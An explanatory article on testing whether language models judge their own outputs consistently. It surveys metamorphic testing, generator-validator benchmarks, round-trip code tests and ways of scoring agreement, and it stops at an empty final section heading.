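# Testing whether a language model recognizes what it generates

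## Background: testing a system when nobody knows the right answer

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People use these models to make things, such as answers, poems or computer programs, and to judge existing work, for instance by checking whether an answer is correct. A tester can check whether the two uses agree by asking a model for something, then asking the same model in a fresh conversation whether the result is what the first request called for.

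A language model's answer to a question sometimes conflicts with its judgment of that same answer. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example from September 2023. OpenAI's ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but answered "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". OpenAI has replaced the model several times since, but the example still shows how to detect an error without knowing the right answer. Anyone who can add knows that the second reply is wrong, but even someone who had never learned to add would know that one of the two must be.

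### The oracle problem

A tester usually tests a program by running it on some input and comparing the output with the correct one. The tester's source for the correct output is called an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behavior from its incorrect behavior, and traces the term to work William Howden published in 1978. An oracle may be a formal specification or an earlier version of the program. If neither is available, a person has to read each output and decide whether it is correct.

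Testers often lack a practical oracle, meaning a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. This is called the oracle problem. For example, to check by brute force that a program has found the shortest route between two points in a large network, a tester would have to list every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of points. Some programs have this problem by nature, because people write them to find an answer they don't already have. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called these programs non-testable.

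One remedy is to have a second team write the same program independently, then run both versions on the same input and compare the outputs. Barr and colleagues call the second version a pseudo-oracle. It can cost as much to write as the first, and if both teams misread the task in the same way, both versions will give the same wrong answer.

### Metamorphic relations

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a method that needs only one program. Testers tended to set aside the tests a program passed as uninformative. Chen and colleagues instead assumed that the program still had a fault and used each passed test to design the next one.

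One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part it has to search. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly reports that 25 is in sixth place, even though it has a bug that makes it skip one element whenever it moves to the upper half. But if 25 is in sixth place, the program should also find its neighbors 18 and 40 in fifth and seventh. Instead, it reports that neither number is in the list.

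Later writers often explain the method with the sine function, as Segura and co-authors do in a survey of the field. Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people can say offhand whether that is right. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the program should return the same value, up to rounding, for π − 12, which is about −8.858. A faulty version that treats the input as degrees instead of radians returns about 0.208 for 12 and about −0.154 for −8.858. Because these values differ, the tester can tell that the program is faulty without knowing what sin(12) is.

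A property of this kind is a metamorphic relation. Write f for the function that the program ought to compute. In its simplest form, a metamorphic relation pairs a relation R between inputs with a relation S between outputs such that, for all inputs x₁ and x₂,

R(x₁, x₂) ⇒ S(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If the inputs stand in relation R, the correct outputs must stand in relation S. For the sine function, R is "x₂ equals π − x₁" and S is equality. S can also be looser than equality. If a database query for customers in Paris or Rome is narrowed to customers in Paris, the new results must be a subset of the old ones, though nobody can say in advance how many there will be.

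*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field's first twenty years, requires the relation to be a necessary property of f, meaning one that follows logically from what f is. It also allows a more general form, in which the second input depends on the first output. For example, if a program reports that the shortest route from a to b runs through c, then the lengths of the shortest routes from a to c and from c to b must add up to the length of the route from a to b. The tester needs the first output to know which c to use in the two further inputs.

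A test has four steps, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* with a model that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The tester picks a source input, "The movie is good", and then replaces a word with a synonym to make a follow-up input, "The movie is excellent". The tester then runs the model on both and checks whether the two labels agree. If the follow-up input depends on the first output, as with the routes, the tester has to run the source input before building the follow-up. Once someone has chosen the relation, a computer can usually do the rest, so one relation can be used on millions of inputs.

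### What a violation shows

If the outputs violate the relation S, the program was wrong on at least one of the inputs, because the correct outputs, f(x₁) and f(x₂), satisfy S. A tester without an oracle cannot tell from the violation alone which outputs are wrong. In the sine example both values are wrong, whereas in the search example the source output was right and the follow-up outputs were wrong.

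A pass is much weaker evidence. A program that returns 0 for every input always satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x), and so does a program that computes the sine correctly and then drops any minus sign. Testing sin(−x) = −sin(x) exposes the second program, since it returns the same positive number for 12 and −12, but the first still passes.

A set of necessary conditions may not be sufficient to show that a program is correct, but in practice a few diverse relations can expose most faults. In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues describe an experiment on six programs in which an average of three to six diverse relations exposed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could detect. They also report that one simple relation uncovered more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two popular compilers (programs that translate source code into a form a machine can run). The testers took a program and an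 input, deleted the statements that the program never reaches on that input, and compiled both versions. The two versions should behave the same on that input, so differences between them revealed faults in the compiler.

### From programs to language models

The oracle problem is severe for language models. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that a question may have several acceptable answers, that replies depend heavily on wording and context, and that the same prompt can yield different replies on different runs. Human labelers may also disagree about what counts as correct. Developers who build on a ready-made model don't need labeled examples to train it, so they usually have none to test it with. By 2026, Zheng and colleagues had surveyed 93 studies involving both metamorphic testing and language models.

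Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the broadest trial of the method on language models up to that time in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which are now old models. The tasks were to answer questions about a passage, decide whether one sentence follows from another, rate how positive a text is, and name the relation between two people or things in a text.

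*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a companion paper on the software, gives an example of such a test on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. GPT-4o was given a passage that defined a cirque as the area in which a glacier forms, and was asked what geological features glaciers form. The instructions told it to write "unknown" if the passage did not contain the answer. GPT-4o wrote "unknown", which was correct because the passage covers where glaciers form, not what they form. The software then added some random spaces to the input, which should not have changed the answer, but GPT-4o wrote "cirque". The software could flag the pair without having the correct answer, because the two outputs differed.

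Cho and colleagues found that the outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests on average. GPT-4 did best at 14% and Hermes 2 worst at 21%. Violation rates varied far more between relations than between models, from about zero for some relations to 80% for one.

Cho and colleagues took their inputs from datasets with human labels, so they could also check which errors the relations missed. In about 27% of tests, the model's answer to the source input was wrong but the relation held. In only about 10%, the source answer was wrong and the relation was violated. The relations therefore caught little more than a quarter of the wrong source answers. Cho and colleagues suggest that this is because a wrong answer to the source input often goes with a similarly wrong answer to the follow-up. The 27% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the rate reached 57% on the task of naming relations,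 where several answers can be right but the comparison used only one. In about another 11% of tests, the source answer was right but the relation was violated. The follow-up answer was probably wrong in those tests, and a test with labels for the source inputs alone would not have examined it.

Some violations, however, were not the model's fault. Cho and colleagues read 967 violations, drawing three at random from each combination of model, task and relation, and judged 62% to be real faults. The share among all violations may differ, because this sample gives relations that rarely fail as much weight as those that often fail. Nearly all of the other 38% were false alarms of two kinds.

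The more common kind came from the follow-up input. Under one relation, a misspelled word should not change the answer. The software applied it to "What is the capital of Chile?" and produced a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. A model that answers the two questions differently has arguably done nothing wrong, because the second is barely a question about capitals. In other failures, the relation predicted a different answer, but the software had changed the text too little to warrant one.

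The other sort of false alarm came from comparing the outputs. To decide whether two free-text answers meant the same, the software used a second, smaller language model that scores similarity of meaning. This model sometimes scored "unknown" and a longer reply to the same effect as different, which accounted for 31% of the false alarms in question answering. In other cases, both answers were true. For example, "son" and "successor" both describe Charles II's relation to Charles I. False alarms from comparing outputs did not occur on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the model has only three permitted answers.

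When the system under test is a language model, a violated relation implies a wrong output only if the relation really holds for that pair of inputs and the comparison has read the outputs correctly. Both conditions are met when testing a square function with the relation x² = (−x)², because a computer can turn x into −x exactly and check whether two numbers are equal. Relations in language are closer to rules of thumb. For example, it is reasonable to assume that replacing a word with a synonym preserves the sentiment label when the only labels are positive, neutral and negative. But if the model rates sentiment on a fine scale, replacing "great" with "superb" may correctly raise the score.

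Chance also affects the results. Cho and colleagues took the 99,099 tests that had failed at first and ran each nine more times. Only 28% failed on all ten runs, though 62% failed on six or more. A single violation may therefore reflect a consistent disagreement between two answers or an unlucky draw from a model that usually gets both right, and only repeating the test can distinguish the two.

### What a model produces as an X, it should identify as an X

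ChatGPT's two replies about 7+8 violate the metamorphic relation that if a model produces something as an X, it should identify it as an X. X might be a correct answer to a sum, a slant rhyme (a near rhyme, such as "worm" and "swarm"), or an argument with a deliberate flaw. The source input is a request for an X. The follow-up input, given to the same model in a fresh conversation, contains the model's response and the question "Is this an X?", and the model should answer yes.

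Li and colleagues, who built a benchmark on this relation, call the model the generator when a tester asks it to produce something and the validator when a tester asks it to judge. The artifact is the output being judged, such as an answer, a rhyme or an argument. Because the follow-up input contains the source output, the relation has the more general form that the 2018 review allows. Such relations were rare in earlier work on language. Of the 191 relations in Cho and colleagues' catalogue, all but seven have the simple form, with one condition on the inputs and another on the outputs.

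The validator is not an oracle, though it may look like one. In their 1998 paper, Chen and colleagues discuss an older device that comes closer, the program checker of the computer scientist Manuel Blum. This is a separate program that verifies another program's output, and any output it rejects is definitely wrong. A validator's rejection of a slant rhyme is less conclusive, because the generator may have failed to produce one or the validator may have failed to recognize one. If the validator accepts, both may be making the same mistake. A model that takes "cat" and "hat" for a slant rhyme will offer the pair on request and then endorse it, and the test will record a pass.

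This test can also raise false alarms if X means something different in the request than in the question. If a tester asks the model to make a sentence funnier and then asks whether the result is funny, the model can answer no without contradicting itself, because a sentence can be funnier than a dull one and still not be funny. But when the validator can only answer yes or no, the tester doesn't have to compare free-text answers, which caused much of the trouble for Cho and colleagues.

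Identifying an artifact as an X is also different from recognizing it as one's own work. The validator judges whether a pair of words is a slant rhyme, and the right answer is the same whoever wrote the pair. A model could pass every test of this kind without being able to tell its own writing from others', or always recognize its own writing and still misjudge its own rhymes.

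## How a generate-then-judge test is built and scored

A generate-then-judge test asks a model to produce an X, then asks it whether the result is an X. The tester has to write a prompt for each step, read the replies and turn a few hundred verdicts into a score. Small choices in this process can change the score a great deal. For example, Li and colleagues tested one model on trivia questions with two judging prompts. The model agreed with its own answers 80% of the time with one prompt and 51% of the time with the other, which is about what guessing would give.

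### One test, step by step

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) built twelve such tests in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. In one of the simplest, the model writes an example of a concept and then judges it.

The tester first chooses the property X. Mancoridis and Hitzig take theirs from existing benchmark questions. They ask the model under test whether a question depends on some concept, meaning a reusable rule or category, and have it name the concept in at most three words. Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction (a heart attack) are examples. A question about which tribe Crazy Horse led doesn't depend on a concept, because answering it requires only a single fact.

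Suppose the concept is the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it. The tester's generation prompt asks for one short example that is clear but not a textbook case. To keep the test valid, the model may not add a definition or an explanation, or say whether the text is an example, since the validator could then copy that verdict instead of reaching its own. A sample in the prompt describes a man who keeps repairing an unreliable car because he has already spent so much on repairs, even though replacing it would cost less per year.

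Suppose a tester asks a model for an example of the sunk cost fallacy. The model's reply is the artifact. The tester then starts a new conversation and pastes the artifact into a judging prompt, which asks whether the text is a valid example of the fallacy and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer. If the first request were still in the conversation, the model could say yes simply because the user had just asked for an example.

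The model M receives a generation prompt p₁ and then a judging prompt p₂, which contains the artifact. Its replies are r₁ = M(p₁) and r₂ = M(p₂). A program then applies a fixed rule to the two replies, setting the score Z to 1 if the verdict in r₂ matches the request and to 0 if it doesn't. The raw agreement rate, C, is the average of Z over all items.

The model can also give its verdict by answering a question. In another of the twelve tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that none of the original answers is right, and adds the option "None of the above". For example, it might change "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?" and keep the old options. The same model then answers the new question. If it picks one of the old options, it has contradicted itself, because it wrote the question to make them all wrong.

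### When a disagreement is a real contradiction

A score of 0 shows that the model contradicted itself only if both prompts concern the same property, the property has a definite boundary, and the generator followed the first prompt. Testers can easily overlook it when one of these conditions isn't met.

The generator's and validator's prompts may name the same concept but differ in meaning. Mancoridis and Hitzig tell the generator to settle any ambiguity in a concept's name by looking at the question it came from, but they show the validator only the name. If the name is "depression", the generator could describe an economic slump, and the validator could reject the description because it isn't of an illness. They also prompt the generator to list examples of a concept, and illustrate the task with the concept "tulip" and the list "rose, sunflower, daisy", none of which is a tulip. A generator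 that copied this pattern would produce lists that a competent validator should reject.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem in one of their own tasks. The generator writes about a set topic as a given persona, and the validator has to say which of two personas is more likely to have written the text. In half of the items, the topic conflicts with the persona. For example, an advocate of gun control might have to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment, the US constitutional right to bear arms. The advocate could sincerely praise the amendment for setting a precedent for changing the Constitution, and a validator could reasonably attribute that text to a supporter of the amendment. Li and colleagues read 40 of the conflicting items and found that a text could satisfy both sides in 22.5% of them, or about 11% of all items in the task. They describe this as extremely rare, but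 a contradiction recorded on one of these items might not be a real one.

Many properties, unlike the correctness of a sum, have borderline cases, which can also affect the score. In one of Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests, the generator answers a question correctly but leaves a key step out of the explanation, and the validator says whether the explanation is incomplete. In their example, the question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the explanation is that 11 is the only one that isn't divisible by 2 or 3. They count this as incomplete because it leaves other divisors unchecked, but a validator could fairly call it complete, since ruling out 9, 10 and 12 is enough to answer the question. Across ten models, validators agreed with generators only 46% of the time on this test, the lowest rate for any of the yes/no tests and slightly worse than guessing. Some of that disagreement probably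 comes from the unclear boundary between complete and incomplete explanations.

A tester can sometimes get a clearer boundary by asking for a comparison. People may disagree about whether a sentence is funny, but it is often obvious which of two sentences is funnier. Li and colleagues therefore ask the generator to make a sentence more humorous, then ask the validator whether the original or the rewrite is more humorous.

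Finally, the generator must have tried to do what the prompt asked, even if it failed. If a model offers "cat" and "hat" as a slant rhyme and later denies that they are one, it has contradicted itself, even though the denial is correct. But a model that refuses the request hasn't offered anything as an X. For example, Mancoridis and Hitzig asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to correctly answer a question about exercise but give a wrong explanation. It declined to write the wrong explanation, so the validator had nothing to contradict.

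Mancoridis and Hitzig also checked for replies that broke the instructions without refusing. They gave 200 artifacts to another model, GPT-5 Pro, and told it to check only whether each one followed the requested format. It flagged 37. The researchers then read ten of the flagged artifacts and ten of the others, and found that all twenty followed the instructions. Because they read only ten of the flagged artifacts, as many as a quarter of the 37 could still have been real violations, but that would be only about 5% of the 200. The check did not test whether the artifacts' content was right.

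### The validator that always says yes

Li and colleagues start from the simplest definition of agreement, which they call naive. Let x be the task input, such as a sentence to make funnier, and let g(x) be the generator's reply. The validator's verdict, v(x, g(x)), is 1 for yes and −1 for no. On the naive definition, the pair is consistent if

v(x, g(x)) = 1,

and a model's score is the percentage of consistent pairs. The trouble is that a validator can score 100% by saying yes every time, without taking any account of the artifact.

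Their remedy is to sometimes ask for the opposite. Before each item, the tester draws a random number r, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If r is 1, the generator has to make the sentence more humorous, and if r is −1, less humorous. The validator always gets the same question, namely whether the new sentence is more humorous than the original. The pair is consistent if

v(x, g(x, r)) = r.

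A validator that always says yes now agrees only when r is 1, which is half of the time. Any validator that ignores the artifact also agrees half of the time on average. If it says yes with probability q, it agrees with probability q on the half of the items where yes is the consistent answer and with probability 1 − q on the other half, which averages to ½ for any q.

Some tasks have no natural opposite request. For these, Li and colleagues show the validator two texts, labeled A and B. One is the text the generator offered as the better answer, and the other is the original sentence or a deliberately wrong answer. The order is randomized, so a validator that always picks A would agree with the generator half the time.

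They applied these designs to six tasks. For the first three tasks in the table, they varied whether the validator received an item that should have the property or one that should not. For the last three, they varied the order of the options. The final column gives the agreement rates they measured for GPT-4 in June 2023.

| Task | Request to the generator | Question to the validator | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
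| Arithmetic | Give a right and a wrong answer to an addition or subtraction problem | Is this answer correct? | 75.6% |
| Plan arithmetic | Change one number in an equation so that the result equals, or doesn't equal, a target | Does the new equation hold for the target? | 62.0% |
| Harmful questions | Reply to a harmful question in a harmless, or harmful, way | Is this text harmful? | omitted |
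| Prompt prioritization | Write about a topic while staying true to a persona | Which of two personas is more likely to have written this? | 52.0% |
| Trivia | Give a right and a misleading answer | Which of the two is right? | 95.3% |
| Style transfer | Rewrite a sentence in a given style | Which version fits the style better? | 94.3% |

In plan arithmetic, the scoring depends on whether the random request was to reach the target or miss it. In one example, the equation is 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and the target is 52. Alpaca-30B, an open model, changed 19 to 7, which makes the left side 61. As a validator, it correctly classified 4 × 7 + 3 × 11 = 52 as false. If the request was to reach 52, the two replies contradict each other, and the generator's output was wrong. If the request was to miss 52, the replies agree.

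Among the OpenAI models, GPT-4 averaged 75.8% over five tasks, GPT-3.5 averaged 79.1% and text-davinci-003 averaged 77.0%. Li and colleagues left the sixth task, harmful questions, out of these averages because the OpenAI models always gave the same stock reply. Alpaca-30B averaged 59.9% over all six tasks. Far stronger models have since replaced all four.

The odd result that GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 came almost entirely from prompt prioritization, where GPT-3.5 scored 79.6% and GPT-4 52.0%. Without this task, GPT-4 would have averaged about 82% and GPT-3.5 about 79%. Li and colleagues read the replies and found that GPT-3.5 often declined to write on a topic that conflicted with its persona. Declining was correct in these cases, but GPT-3.5 began its refusals by stating the persona, so the validator could answer mostly by matching the description. Agreement can be high because the artifact reveals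 the answer, which is also why Mancoridis and Hitzig forbid the generator to label its examples.

Agreement can depend heavily on the form of the judging question, as the two trivia prompts show. When Alpaca-30B was shown its right and misleading answers side by side, it picked the one it had offered as right 79.9% of the time. When it was shown one answer and had to call it true or false, agreement was 51.3%. The generator's accuracy was the same in both designs, and the validator was right about equally often on a separate set of answers with known labels (65% and 66%). One plausible reason for the gap is that choosing between two answers requires only a preference, whereas calling a single answer true or false requires a confidence threshold. An agreement rate therefore describes a model together with a particular pair of generating and judging prompts, and rates from different designs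 are hard to compare.

### Correcting for chance

Guessing gives 50% agreement on a yes/no question but only 20% on a question with five options. A raw rate of 60% is therefore much more impressive in the second case. To put such tests on one scale, Mancoridis and Hitzig use chance-corrected agreement:

(C − p) / (1 − p).

C is the raw agreement rate and p is the rate that guessing would give. The numerator is how far the model's agreement rate exceeds guessing, and the denominator is the most it could exceed guessing. Guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. A raw rate of 60% becomes 0.2 on the yes/no question and 0.5 on the one with five options. A negative score means that the model agrees with itself less often than it would by guessing.

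Mancoridis and Hitzig set p to 1/2 for their ten yes/no tests. They use 1/4 for the test where the model moves the right answer to the previous option. For the "None of the above" test they use 1/5, which assumes the original question had four options. A true/false question has three options after the change, so a guess would be right more than 1/5 of the time, and the formula would make the model look slightly better than it is.

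An earlier measure uses the same data differently. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models for examples and non-examples of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether its output was an example. Their incoherence score is twice the rate at which the verdict does not match the request. A score of 0 means the model never misjudged its own output, and 1 means it did no better than guessing.

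For GPT-4o the incoherence score was 0.64, which means that 32% of its verdicts failed to match and 68% matched. Applying the chance correction to the same 68% gives

(0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36.

On a yes/no test with agreement rate C, doubling the rate of disagreement gives 2(1 − C) and correcting for chance gives 2C − 1, so the two scores always add up to 1. The same result can therefore appear as 68% agreement, a chance-corrected score of 0.36, or a doubled disagreement rate of 0.64. Higher is better for all but the last. GPT-4's 75.8% in the tests by Li and colleagues becomes about 0.52 after the chance correction, roughly halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

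### Endorsement bias

Chance correction compares a validator with a coin toss, but a poor validator may instead have an endorsement bias, a tendency to say yes whatever it is shown. If a test contains only examples, a validator that accepts everything gets 100% raw agreement. Its corrected score is also perfect, (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1, and would be for any value of p.

The bias stops paying off if the tester requests as many non-examples as examples and always asks whether the artifact is an example. Let a be the share of examples that the validator accepts, and b the share of non-examples that it accepts. It agrees with the generator when it accepts an example or rejects a non-example, so

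C = (a + (1 − b)) / 2.

When p = ½, the chance-corrected score 2C − 1 equals a − b, the rate at which the validator accepts examples minus the rate at which it accepts non-examples. A validator that accepts everything (a = b = 1) or rejects everything (a = b = 0) scores 0.

Mancoridis and colleagues balanced their test this way, with five examples and five non-examples for each concept, so GPT-4o's 0.36 is the difference between its two acceptance rates. It could have accepted 90% of its examples and 54% of its non-examples, which would suggest a validator that is too generous, or 50% and 14%, which would suggest one that is too strict. A tester should therefore report both rates.

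In a second procedure, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write new questions, answer them, and grade the answers. Because a model that approved everything would have looked perfectly consistent, they also asked the models for slightly incorrect answers, which the models should mark wrong.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also request invalid examples, but they then ask the validator whether the text is an invalid example, so "yes" is again the consistent reply. All ten of their yes/no tests work this way, so a validator that said yes to every question would get a perfect score on each. They acknowledge that separating endorsement bias from real consistency needs more work.

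Their design does catch a validator that tends to accept the text itself, since such a validator would deny that a non-example is invalid. Mistral AI's Mistral Large may be one. It called 82% of its examples valid, but only 28% of its non-examples invalid. If calling a text "not invalid" amounts to accepting it, Mistral Large accepted 82% of its examples and 72% of its non-examples, a difference of only 10 percentage points. Someone would have to read the non-examples to determine whether the validator was too generous or the generator wrote non-examples that were in fact valid, because averaging over many concepts can't settle this.

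Balancing also requires non-examples of suitable difficulty. If a model is asked for two words that are not a slant rhyme and answers "table" and "guitar", even a weak validator will reject the pair, and b will be low merely because the example was easy. Mancoridis and Hitzig try to avoid this by asking for invalid examples that are clear but not standard.

### Round trips between descriptions and programs

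A tester can also have the model turn its artifact back into the kind of text it started from, instead of asking for a verdict. *Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) does this with computer programs, using a method called IdentityChain. The model first writes a program from a description of what the program should do. Then it sees only the program and writes a new description of it. Finally, it writes a second program from its own description. If both translations preserved the meaning, the two programs should behave the same way.

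Min and colleagues compare the two programs by running both on the same test inputs and checking whether the outputs match, including any error messages. This avoids having a model judge whether two texts mean the same thing. It also works when both programs are wrong, because their outputs can still match. But the comparison covers only the inputs tried, an average of 16.5 per problem in one of their two problem sets and three in the other, so programs that match on all of them may still differ on other inputs.

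Like the label on an example, the artifact can leak information. A program's name, such as "has_close_elements", often reveals its purpose. If the first program was faulty, the model might describe what the name suggests instead of what the code does. Min and colleagues therefore replace the name with "func" after the first program.

The round trip can continue for as many steps as the tester likes. Let D₀ be the original description and P₀ the first program. The model then writes each description Dᵢ₊₁ from the program Pᵢ, and each program Pᵢ₊₁ from Dᵢ₊₁. The model is self-consistent on D₀ if Pᵢ, Dᵢ₊₁ and Pᵢ₊₁ have the same meaning for every i. The definition doesn't require P₀ to match D₀, so a model can misread the original description and still be self-consistent if it carries the same mistake through every later step. Min and colleagues call a self-consistent model strongly self-consistent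 if P₀ is also correct.

In their tests on 163 programming problems, GPT-4's first program was correct 74.8% of the time. GPT-4 was self-consistent over five steps on 76.1% of the problems but strongly self-consistent on only 63.8%. The difference, 12.3% or about 20 problems, consists of cases where it preserved the behavior of a wrong program. GPT-3.5's first program was correct nearly as often, at 71.8%, but the model was self-consistent on only 50.3% of the problems. A model can therefore be correct on a problem without being self-consistent, or the reverse. Like a validator that accepts everything, a model that wrote the same program for every description would be perfectly self-consistent but useless.

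All eleven models in that study are now old, but others have extended the approach. *ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025) arranges round trips in a tree, so that one starting text leads to many chains of reversible changes, such as translation into another language and back. It uses numerical representations of the texts to compare how similar their meanings are. On four of five language pairs, its scores correlated above 0.7 with the rankings from a 2024 machine translation competition, even though it used no reference translations.

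*MuCoCo* (Chua, Lwin and Soremekun, 2026) tested more recent models with a simpler relation. It takes an existing coding problem and changes the program without changing what it does, for example by renaming the variables. The model gets both versions, and its answers should pass and fail the same tests. Across seven models and about 148,000 pairs, 14.8% of the pairs revealed an inconsistency. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 2.9%. Because the tester makes the change, the model is never shown its own output. The method measures sensitivity to irrelevant changes, so a model could do well on it and still reject its own programs.

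### Asking which answers are wrong

When a validator rejects an artifact, either the generator or the validator may be wrong. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, test the validator alone by comparing its own answers. They show a model a question with several possible answers and ask which are correct, and separately ask which are incorrect. Every possible answer should appear in exactly one of the two replies.

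One question asks for the greatest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000. The options are 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. In March 2025, GPT-4 correctly chose 9, but when asked for the incorrect answers, it listed 9, 10 and 11.

To score such a pair of replies, Ahn and Yin first work out which answers the second reply leaves as correct. Let A be the set of answers that the model calls correct, and B the set of options that it does not call incorrect. They measure the overlap between these sets with a standard formula called F1, which is twice the number of shared members divided by the total size of the two sets:

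inconsistency = 1 − 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

In the example, A contains only 9 and B contains 7 and 8, so the sets share nothing and the inconsistency is 1, the maximum. If GPT-4 had listed only 10 and 11 as incorrect, B would have been 7, 8 and 9, and the inconsistency would have been 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A check for options that appear in both lists would miss this second case, where the model would have left 7 and 8 out of both replies.

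On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4 averaged 40 over three sets of questions about mathematics and equations in scientific papers. Five open models averaged between 60 and 80. When Ahn and Yin repeated the test five times, the standard deviation of the scores was less than one point. Replacing "correct" with "right" or "appropriate" usually changed the scores by a few points, and by almost ten at most.

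A model may score as inconsistent because it has trouble with the word "incorrect", rather than because it holds conflicting views about the answers. When Ahn and Yin added a reminder that the incorrect options are those that differ from the correct ones, GPT-4's inconsistency fell. They also report a correlation of 0.67 between a model's inconsistency and its error rate on a test of understanding negation. With only six models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, so the effect of the reminder is better evidence.

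Blank replies complicate the comparison between models. The open models often broke the format or stopped early, so the program that read their replies found no answer. If both replies are blank, A is empty and B contains every option, so the formula gives the maximum inconsistency even though the model hasn't contradicted itself. The high scores of the open models therefore partly measure failures to follow the format. Ahn and Yin regard the maximum score for blank replies as an advantage, because a broken model shouldn't look consistent.

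### Repeated runs and excluded items

A model can give different replies to the same prompt, so a single run may not be representative. Having the validator judge the same artifact several times shows whether its verdict is stable. Having the generator produce new artifacts shows how often the model contradicts itself on that kind of request. Repeated verdicts on one artifact can't show this, because a model that reliably rejects one bad example may still accept others.

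Mancoridis and Hitzig reran 200 items five times each and calculated the share of runs that produced each item's more common outcome, agreement or disagreement. The average was 92.3%. This makes the results look more repeatable than they are, because one of two outcomes must occur in at least three of five runs. Coin tosses would average about 69%. On a scale where coin tossing is 0 and perfect repeatability is 1, the result is about 0.75. Disagreements were somewhat less stable than agreements, at 87.6% compared with 93.3%. The test of incomplete reasoning, which has an unclear boundary, was among the least stable, at 85.9%.

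Min and colleagues instead removed most of the randomness with greedy decoding, in which the model chooses the most probable next piece of text at every step. This also saves work, because a model that writes exactly the same program twice in a chain will keep repeating itself, and the tester can stop. The drawback is that each item yields only one outcome, so a contradiction that occurs in a third of ordinary conversations may never appear.

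Testers also have to decide which items to leave out. Mancoridis and Hitzig exclude an item if the model finds no concept in the question, answers the original multiple-choice question incorrectly, or refuses to write an explanation. They also exclude questions to which "None of the above" can't sensibly apply. For example, one question asks which of three books on a shelf is leftmost. The options name all three, so one of them must be right.

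These checks exclude many items. Among the items that reached each check, 15% had no usable concept, 13% had a wrong original answer, models refused 8% of the requests for explanations, and 25% of the questions in the "None of the above" test were unsuitable. The results therefore describe agreement on questions that a model can already answer, where agreement is probably higher than on other questions. Mancoridis and Hitzig start every model on the same questions and do not replace the ones they drop, so no model receives easier substitutes. The remaining sets still differ somewhat between models, because each model's own replies determine most of its exclusions.

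Studies also differ in how they treat unusable replies. Mancoridis and Hitzig leave refusals and missing replies out of the score. Chua and colleagues count two invalid replies as consistent if no test can distinguish them, whereas Ahn and Yin count two blank replies as completely inconsistent. A model that returned nothing would have no score in the first study, a perfect score in the second and the worst possible score in the third.

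## How often models reject their own examples, and whether consistent models are more reliable

Three studies published between 2023 and 2026 measured how well language models judge what they can produce. GPT-4o contradicted itself more often than any other model in the second study, but agreed with itself almost perfectly on several tests in the third. This difference is probably due partly to how the tests were designed.

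### Comparing models with people

A person who can write a good summary can usually recognize one too. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that this doesn't hold for models, because developers train them to reproduce expert text, and they might learn to do so without learning to understand it. Let g measure how well someone generates on a task t, and let u measure how well they understand the same kind of output. The hypothesis is that if a person and a model have the same g, then

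u(person, t) − u(model, t) > ε,

where ε is a margin large enough to matter.

One study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarization, common sense and inference. In one version of each task, the model wrote a response and paid workers judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model had to select the correct response from a set of options. At least one model beat people at generating but did worse than people at selecting on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did so on seven.

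The models did worse when the wrong options were more plausible. On XSUM, a summarization dataset, GPT-4 always selected the right summary when the wrong ones came from unrelated documents, but only 19% of the time when the wrong ones contained subtle errors. People remained accurate in both cases.

However, GPT-4 wrote the options with subtle errors, while a person wrote the correct one. To produce the errors, West and colleagues swapped up to two names or other details in the source text and had GPT-4 respond to the altered version. In a separate comparison, workers often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones because GPT-4's were longer and more elegant. If GPT-4 has the same preference when it selects, it could pick the wrong summary for its style.

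In a second experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions about text they had generated, and people answered the same questions more accurately. West and colleagues did not test people on their own writing, but assumed that people would answer questions about it almost perfectly.

Some of the errors that West and colleagues illustrate are also debatable. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years saving money and sketching designs, after which one of them, Bob, sketches a two-story house. When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 replied that the story mentions it once. The researchers count this as wrong because Bob must have sketched many designs over the years, but the story mentions only one sketch by Bob.

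The gap between producing and judging often reversed when the request was precise. For example, one task was to write a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. On such tasks, GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its own text met the constraint than at writing text that did. So these early results don't support a general rule that models produce better than they judge. They also mostly compare a model's accuracy with a person's, which can't measure how often the model contradicts itself.

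### Examples, non-examples and the model's own verdict

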